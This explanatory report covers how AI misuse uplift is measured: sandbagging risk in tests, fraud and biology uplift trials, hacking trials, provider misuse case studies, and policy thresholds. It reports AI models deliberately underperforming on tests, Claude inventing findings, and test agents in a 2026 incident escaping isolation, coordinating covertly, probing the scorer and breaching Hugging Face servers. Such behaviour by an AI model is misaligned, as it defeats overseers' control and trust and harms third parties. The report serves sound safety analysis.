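A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if the model may have recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model could behave differently in the two settings and, in the worst case, deliberately underperform when tested. Recognising the test does not easily explain a completed attack, but a failed one could mean that the model lacked the skill, ran out of tokens, refused, or did not try. An assessor can check whether the model fails tasks easier than ones it has solved, read the record of what it attempted, and briefly train a copy on successful examples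 to see whether its score rises by more than that training could explain. These checks may expose a model that holds back clumsily, but they are much less likely to catch one that fails where a weaker model would. A safety argument that depends on a low score therefore needs other support, such as limits on who can use the model and what it can access.

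## Rated explanations and trials with people

The agents on AISI's cyber ranges worked alone. But in many threat models, a person does the work and asks an AI model for advice. To test that advice, assessors can rate the model's answers, or they can give people a task, let only some of them use the model, and compare how they do. Only a trial with people measures uplift, because even an excellent answer does little to help someone who already knew it or can't follow it.

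### Rating advice on fraud

Rating answers takes so little effort that one study can cover many models and situations. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from five companies. The researchers, who work at AISI, looked for functions of recent models that criminals might exploit and picked out web search and advanced reasoning. They link advanced reasoning to long-term planning. A model that plans well might help a fraudster coordinate the stages of a scam and change tactics when a victim responds unexpectedly.

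With help from police and policy experts, the researchers wrote scenarios for romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each scenario had three versions, for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with technical skills, and an organised group. Each conversation had twelve questions, two for each of six stages from planning to reaching more victims. After comparing GPT-4.1's ratings with those of human experts, the researchers used it to rate 20,088 answers on two six-point scales.

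| Rating | Actionability | Share of answers | Information access | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
| 3 | A draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Information organised more efficiently than by hand | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance with troubleshooting, or better | 7.5% |

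(The shares for a rating of 3 follow by subtraction.)

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help, and the actionability ratings support this. The ratings for information access are less reassuring. A quarter of the answers got exactly 3, which means the model had organised the material better than a person searching by hand would. An attacker who can look up facts but cannot organise them would need this kind of help. But the experts estimated what people could find with a search engine rather than measuring it, so a rating of 3 is an informed opinion about uplift.

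The ratings, like AgentHarm's scores, also depend on both a model's skill and how readily it complies. Two of the models were "uncensored" versions, further trained to remove their refusals, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability. When the questions sounded innocent, an uncensored Llama model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest predicted actionability, at 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable, had the lowest, at 1.45. This shows that Claude's safeguards worked against simple attempts to get round them, but it doesn't show how much Claude could have helped without them.

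Among the six models that can reason before answering, more reasoning went with more helpful answers on both scales, which bears more directly on general skill. The analysis controlled for differences between the models, so their size and age don't explain this. Refusals take little reasoning, which may explain part of the association.

The study is weaker evidence about planning than its choice of functions suggests. Because the researchers fixed all twelve questions in advance to compare framings fairly, no plan met an obstacle and had to be revised.

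### Diagnosing failed experiments

Other rated tests come closer to measuring explanation, because their questions are about why something failed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 44% on biology and 38% on chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which would be a little over 80% on the biology questions.

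AISI also tested models on questions that combine text with photographs like those a novice might take in the lab. Models overtook the experts on these questions in mid-2025. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts in their own specialities on a separate set of virology questions.

These results are impressive, but the person who writes a test question has already done some of the diagnosis by describing the relevant symptoms in the right terms. A novice may not notice that a liquid has turned cloudy, or may not think it worth mentioning. Similarly, a doctor will make a worse diagnosis if a patient says only that he feels unwell than if the doctor has a good set of notes.

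### Trials of written plans

The earliest trials of uplift in biology compared written plans. In a 2024 RAND study, experts, students and novices planned a hypothetical biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, so the study tested the models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI's trial that year used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and students gained 0.25, but these gains were not statistically significant either.

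Anthropic has run similar trials on its own models. In a 2025 trial, novices with Claude did somewhat better than novices without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In 2026, alongside Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, but no plan was fully viable.

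Average scores can rise a great deal without any plan becoming workable, because a plan earns marks for each correct part even if a single error would make it fail. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that the model helped trained biologists write better plans, but much weaker evidence that they came closer to succeeding.

AISI instead asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure and counted how many were feasible. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

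Odds are not the same as probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of people with the internet alone write a feasible protocol, which is one success for every nine failures. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 gives 4.7 successes for every nine failures, or 4.7 out of 13.7, which is about 34%. The ends of the confidence interval would correspond to 24% and 47%. With other baselines, the same odds ratio would raise the success rate by quite different amounts.

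| Success with the internet alone (invented) | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if success without a model were very rare. The article also says that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the figure of 4.7 is for writing a protocol. AISI carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check that its marking scheme identified workable ones.

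Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect across eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a desk. They recruited 57 novices and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and that they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The 4.16 is probably also an odds ratio, because the largest gain on any single set was only about fourfold, and an overall ratio of accuracies could not exceed the largest ratio for a single set. Ten of the participants, all from outside science and engineering, did the multiple-choice and written tasks, so the result represents fewer people than the number of answers suggests.

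### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to practical work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that stand in for a type of dual-use virology. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and participants had to choose their own materials from a stocked laboratory. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

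Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't show that the models made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without models was 6.6%, the rate with them could have been from about 2% to 17%.

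The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them. But the results for these steps are not independent, since a participant who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way.

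After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The estimate suggests that a novice with an AI model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate loss and a more than twofold gain. The researchers put the probability of any gain at 85.5%.

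The same analysis is a rough check on the argument that small gains multiply along a chain of tasks. If success at each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The estimate for the actual core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The intervals are wide, but the gains were uneven across tasks, and the more able participants probably succeeded at several tasks with or without help. Both factors would make the combined gain smaller than multiplication suggests.

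### Why plans improve more than results

Hong's trial had few successes, which explains some of the uncertainty in its results but not the whole contrast with AISI's. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.7, starting from 6.6%, about 19 of the 77 people with models should have finished, but only four did. Either help from a model affects writing a plan differently from carrying it out, or some other difference between the trials matters a great deal.

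The usual explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising rather than by reading. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they wanted to see how things were done. In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an early version of the setup used a ChatGPT model that could see and talk. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text model that replaced it, o1, made fewer such mistakes, but users found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

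However, tacit skill does not explain all of Hong's results. Cell culture depends heavily on it, yet more than half of the participants without models succeeded at this task, and the models seem to have helped most there. They helped least in a task where participants had to analyse information and choose the right materials, which the models often got wrong. People with models requested materials sooner than the others but chose correctly at about the same rate. This task could have been done at a desk, and participants failed at it partly because the models' reasoning or knowledge was inadequate. Better models could therefore improve the results even if participants' manual skills stayed the same.

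Hong's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain supplies and set up a laboratory themselves. Writing a plan doesn't require this either, yet it may be an attacker's main obstacle.

Many participants also used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although diagnosing a failed experiment often depends on what it looks like. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to the same models, so the novices must have ignored or spoiled some good answers. A beginner may be unable to tell a right answer from a confident wrong one, or may not know what to ask next.

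In Hong's group, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, though the estimate was imprecise. AISI says that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. In neither case was the amount of use randomly assigned, and a persistent person may both ask more questions and repeat an experiment more often.

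The Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants, all without laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed a three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four with o1 and three without, but its account of who succeeded adds up to only two without o1. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is more useful for showing how people and models work together than for measuring uplift.

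These physical results may already be out of date, since the models in Hong's trial were from mid-2025 and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. It also reports that o4-mini, an older model, wrote a working procedure and ran it on a laboratory robot. A robot can replace some manual skill, though a lone novice is unlikely to have one.

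These trials studied novices, who may be less of a concern than users with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect on cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

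### Hacking trials and the agents that followed

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at RAND, commissioned by AISI, in which access to AI generally made no significant difference to whether people completed cyberattacks. The 157 participants, who varied in skill, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems, and half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Hacking happens entirely on a computer, so people should gain much more from AI there if manual skill is the main obstacle.

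These results resemble Hong's even though the work needed no laboratory skill. The gap between written and physical uplift may therefore arise partly because models help more with producing one good answer than with completing a long task in which every part must work. Like Hong's participants, the hackers seemed to gain most in the early stages. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave novices some basic skill, or the motivation to carry on. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of 38 novices, similarly found that people with model-written code got nearly one step further on average.

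The evidence on who gains most is mixed. On the easiest attack in the RAND trial, access to AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Skilled teams with agents did much better than skilled teams without them, but weaker teams with agents did worse than weaker teams without them. However, the organisers did not assign the agents at random, and the RAND participants used chatbots, which leave more of the work to the person than agents do.

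Within a month of publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up that changes how to read it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts and no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

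No novices took part in the follow-up, so it does not measure uplift directly. A beginner might fail to install the agent, or give up when it stalled. But people with chatbots almost never completed the harder attacks in the earlier trial, and in the follow-up an agent completed them with almost no help. For tasks of this kind, the person's weaknesses matter much less, because the agent does the reasoning, revises the plan and types the commands. A trial of chatbots can therefore badly underestimate the uplift from an agent that uses the same model, at least against practice systems with nobody defending them.

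### Separating explanation from facts

The trials described here compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, so they can't show whether a gain came from quicker access to facts, from reasoning or from explanation.

One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of a model's explanations from the effect of the facts it supplies. Both groups received the published paper on which the task was based, so the researchers describe it as a test of interpreting a paper with or without a model's help. They expect that providing the paper reduced the possible uplift. Participants could still get other facts from the models, so a gain would not be due to explanation alone.

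A better test could use a harmless task, such as repairing a faulty radio. Researchers could randomly assign novices to five groups, all with internet access.

| Group | Extra help | What a gain over the group above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | A dossier with every fact needed for the repair | Having the facts collected |
| 3 | The dossier and a model that only quotes passages from it | Finding the right fact quickly |
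| 4 | The dossier and a model that says what to do next, without reasons | The model's diagnosis and planning |
| 5 | The dossier and a model that also explains why | Explanation |

If the success rates were 10%, 45%, 47%, 50% and 50%, the facts would account for nearly all of the uplift. If the rates were 10%, 15%, 18%, 45% and 60%, most of it would come from reasoning and explanation. The researchers would have to check the conversations for facts that were missing from the dossier, because those facts would give the last two groups extra information as well as reasoning.

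The Los Alamos researchers suggest two improvements to this test. The first is to add obstacles that are hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples. In the radio, a mislabelled part would make a correct repair fail, and the participant would have to work out why. The second is to divide the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Researchers could then see where the model helps without relying on the few people who reach the end.

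At the end, everyone should repair a second radio with a different fault and no help. The fourth group might do well on the first radio and badly on the second, because they had relied on the model instead of working out the repair themselves. If the fifth group did better on the second radio, they would have learned something from the explanations. This difference matters for threat models in which an attacker loses access to the AI model partway through.

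Researchers would need about 90 people per group, or 450 in all, to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one under the usual statistical standards. That is almost three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, but an afternoon with a radio costs far less than eight weeks in a laboratory. The researchers could make the task more like laboratory work by letting half of each group switch the radio on only once a day. When tests are scarce, people can't keep trying things until something works, so a good explanation of the last failure should help more.

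## Misuse and incidents in deployed systems

Records of how real attackers use AI models are the most direct evidence of which skills they want, because the attackers choose what to ask, whereas in a trial the researchers choose the task and the participants. The companies that run the models hold many of these records, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish case studies from them.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude

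In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

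Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes that let another operator take over. People chose the targets and decided when to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to six hours, or roughly 1% to 14% of the combined time.

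The operators had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work. They also had to check its results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that GTG-1002 changed less than Anthropic suggests. The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how hard the work was, and an ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of a scan. The group relied mostly on free, standard tools and seems to have failed to breach most of its targets. Outsiders can't easily check the account, because Anthropic's report contains no technical traces of the attack, though its 2026 report includes them for several other groups. Anthropic also uses the report to urge security teams to adopt the kind of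 AI it sells.

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude worked autonomously is that it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. The kind of work Claude did is better evidence, because a scanner is also fast but doesn't write attack code for a flaw it has just found, or read a stolen database and pick out the information useful to a spy. The low success rate means little unless we know how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have breached. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can do much of the labour in a skilled group's operation, but it does not show that the group needed the model.

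It is harder to say how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic writes that Claude broke the attack into smaller tasks for other copies of itself, but also that the group's own software tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. That software, a harness, may have supplied part of the skill, as some harnesses did on ARC-AGI-3.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They counted how many techniques each one used from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30, while the median account used 16, and several accounts that they rated low-risk used more than 30. They conclude that GTG-1002 was unusually dangerous because of how it linked the techniques together, which the catalogue has no entry for. If they are right, planning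 mattered most, but it is also the skill for which the records least clearly separate the model's contribution from that of the people who built the harness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a few months after the campaign, identified no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. Anthropic later disrupted some operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, though people usually still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

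### Phishing, activism and an unknown flaw

Three other cases show how widely misuse varies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking operators who used ChatGPT for phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information or gain access). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unreported software flaw.

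| Case | Work the model did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Most of the hands-on intrusion and the sorting of stolen data | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Phishing group, 2025 | Wrote emails in Chinese, English and Japanese; repaired code | Asked for changes of tone and detail; probably sent the emails themselves | Faster work; success of the emails unknown |
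| Lone activist, 2026 | Helped to find weaknesses, write attack code and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose targets and gave the agents their tasks | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminal group, 2026 | Probably helped to find the flaw and write code to exploit it | Planned the mass attack | Google found the flaw and may have prevented the attack |

Anthropic presents the activist as an example of how AI turns low-level "hacktivists" into advanced attackers. One person broke into a third of the targets, but the case study doesn't establish how skilled they were beforehand. An earlier case comes closer to showing uplift. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. If Anthropic judged the seller's ability correctly, the model supplied a skill that the seller lacked.

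Finding the flaw that the criminals exploited would have taken reasoning. The program required a second login check, but its developer had written in an exception that contradicted this rule. Tools that search for crashes tend to miss such mistakes because they don't make the program crash. Google thinks language models are good at finding these mistakes because they can work out what the developer intended. But Google did not see the criminals use a model, and it doesn't believe they used its own. It inferred AI's involvement from the attack code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features suggest that a model wrote the code, but they are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

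### What most attackers ask for

Of the 832 attackers' accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the score gives more weight to work inside a victim's network.

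Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that attackers use language models mostly as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Many of the requests OpenAI saw, such as translating text or changing code, could have been innocent. These findings support the idea that attackers want general skills, though much of the work is programming. As with Mythos Preview, skill at ordinary software work may explain the results without any broader gain in reasoning.

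Attackers may need less explanation as agents improve. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details. Very often they may not have understood the systems they had broken into. Their situation resembles that of participants in the hypothetical radio trial whose model tells them what to do without explaining why, except that Claude also carried out the steps.

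Explanation probably matters more when people must do something physical. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. They had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third review the code. When a test rocket apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The group already had hardware and expertise, so Claude added to a capability they partly had.

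In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to help design the study, analyse data and edit the results. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, but its safeguards had confined the work to two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so the case shows little about what a stronger model would have added. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that either scientist intended harm, so these are better examples of dual-use work than of misuse.

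A French advertising firm used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, with no malicious user behind the intrusion. The test ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined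 the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent, during its active periods, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. They also adapted when something stopped them. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system the agents had been communicating through, without realising how they were using it, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. SafeWork-F1's agents could not recover from failures like this. The targets in this incident were also real systems, without the route to the goal that a cyber range lays out in advance.

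However, much of this effort was pointless. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), said they were looking for answers to the test. Most had already obtained the correct answers illegitimately, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had got them. This assumption was false, so although the agents planned well enough to break into Hugging Face's servers, doing so did not improve their scores.

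The intrusion is relevant to the third link in the claim about general skills because it shows that the models' skills work on real systems outside the test. It isn't evidence about uplift, since no person became more capable. It is also imperfect evidence of general skill, because the test was about hacking and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of probing the surrounding systems. The agents' coordination is better evidence of general skill, because OpenAI believes it began when they carried over behaviour from training in which they were allowed to work together, which would be unintended transfer.

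In this case, the agents' capabilities were distinct from their tendencies. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it had ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. An attacker using a model that anyone can download could leave these out.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their more detailed counts are estimates. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

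### What providers cannot see

Each provider sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI could not verify what the phishing group did outside ChatGPT, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Schneier's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) predicted that by the following year attackers would run models on their own computers, where providers could not monitor them. Anthropic's 2026 cases show that many attackers still use commercial models, some with stolen access keys, but cannot show how many have stopped using them.

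The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are notable and novel, not typical. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because the accounts had enough detail to be classified. Even a complete list of detected cases could be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use a model to write code and 100 use it to run live attacks, and that the provider catches 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its records would contain 50 code writers and 40 live attackers. Live attacks would make up 44% of detected cases but only 9% of all cases. The bias could also go the other way if live attackers are better at hiding.

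Changes in detection can look like changes in behaviour. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The most serious gap is that nobody observed the same attackers without a model. Anthropic's 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, but a case study shows only the harm caused with AI. GTG-1002 was well resourced and might have hired more people instead. OpenAI's more reassuring conclusion, that its models gave the hacking groups no novel capabilities, also lacks this comparison, and a model that supplies nothing new may still save an attacker weeks of work.

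Victims' records could partly fill this gap. Investigators could use them to compare how long similar groups took to get from first access to theft before and after adopting AI. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, partly because defences change over time, but it would include attacks carried out without a model.

### Agreement with the controlled tests

The observed cases are broadly consistent with RAND's finding that an agent did much better at hacking than people with chatbots. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's 2025 report mostly sped up their existing work, while many of the attackers in Anthropic's later cases handed whole stages of an operation to the AI. Guru and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant difference in risk between attackers who used only a chat window and those who used coding agents. Their risk score measures how worrying a case is, not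 whether the attack succeeded, so their result is weak evidence against RAND's finding.

Few attackers asked models for help inside a network, a less ambitious use than the cyber range results would suggest. Timing may explain part of this, because the 832 accounts date from March 2025 to March 2026, before AISI reported the first complete range attack by Mythos Preview. In its 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models, which have stronger safeguards. Observed misuse therefore lags behind tests of the newest models and can't show what an attacker would gain from unrestricted access to one.

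Unlike AISI's ranges, the observed cases also include an opponent. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software had detected its tools and, if so, rebuild the tools until they went undetected. This is a narrow kind of replanning with unusually clear feedback, but it suggests that the lack of defenders in the ranges is not always a reason to discount their results.

In biology, the trials found large gains in written work and no clear gain in completing laboratory work. The observed cases likewise consist mostly of study designs, data analysis and grant applications. But Anthropic's records cover what researchers type, not their experiments, so they would look much the same even if the help had made a difference in the laboratory.

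## Turning test results into a dual-use judgement

Someone has to decide which findings from tests, trials and misuse records justify extra safeguards for a new model, limited access to it or no release at all. One approach is to set a general threshold, such as an amount of training computation, and treat every model above it with more care. The other is to name particular harms and act when a model gives some actor the ability to cause one of them. Official texts tend to mix the two.

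### General triggers

The best argument for a general trigger is that nobody can list every harm in advance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline puts this first among the difficulties, because people can use a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered. If a model plans better than any before it, some of the new risks may come from uses nobody has written a test for. Another advantage of using training computation as the trigger is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

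The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

Beam, the open model from Reflection AI, uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and its initial training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for a systemic-risk model. Beam then went through four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors. If each processor averaged 260 trillion operations a second, roughly a tenth of its maximum, this stage would bring the total to about 10^25. Whether Beam meets the threshold may therefore depend on how carefully the computation used in reinforcement learning is measured.

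A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years later, developers could match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24, and the new model would escape the presumption. Meanwhile, ordinary models keep growing past the threshold. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, the experts who led the drafting cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They suggest raising the threshold, letting companies contest the presumption quickly, or using measures of capability as well as computation.

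A capability index measures what a model can do, so it would catch an efficient small model that a computation threshold misses. But it can only be used once there is a model to test, and a model can be much better at hacking than its general score predicts, as Epoch AI's cyber index is designed to show. Either trigger is easier to defend as a reason for further tests than as a final judgement. A false alarm then leads only to some extra testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold might never be examined closely.

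### Thresholds for named harms

A threshold for a specific harm lets a developer decide which safeguards to build because it comes with a threat model, which a general measure of ability lacks. Ordinary users can also keep using the model for planning. Nearly everyone who plans a project benefits from better planning, so restricting the skill itself would greatly disadvantage engineers and students in order to inconvenience a few attackers.

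Under this approach, general skill counts towards a dual-use judgement only when it makes a named harm easier to cause. If a new model is much better at planning than the last one, a criminal group that has stolen passwords but can't coordinate an intrusion may now be able to carry one out. A group that lacks a controlled material is still stuck, however good its plan. The improvement therefore crosses the threshold for the intrusion but not for the harm that requires the material, and a test could prove either judgement wrong.

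The obvious weakness of this approach is that the list of harms may be incomplete. The group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons was working on conventional rockets, which many such lists omit. A developer could release a model that passes every test on its list but still helps with a harm the list omits. This is a good reason to keep a general trigger as well, but not to treat every capable model as dangerous.

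### The American definition and guideline

The 2023 executive order that defined a dual-use foundation model combined the two approaches. Its definition required broad use, high performance at dangerous tasks and at least tens of billions of parameters. The size condition looks dated, because even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed strong reasoning in ADeLe's tests. The definition would exclude that model regardless of its capabilities.

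President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Five days earlier, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had published the second draft of its guideline, NIST AI 800-1, which borrows the definition. The guideline seems to have stayed a draft. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of public comments on 15 March 2025. In a note dated March 2026, Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still calls it a draft. NIST has since turned to other problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance from NIST's renamed AI centre on agents that bypass their operators' controls.

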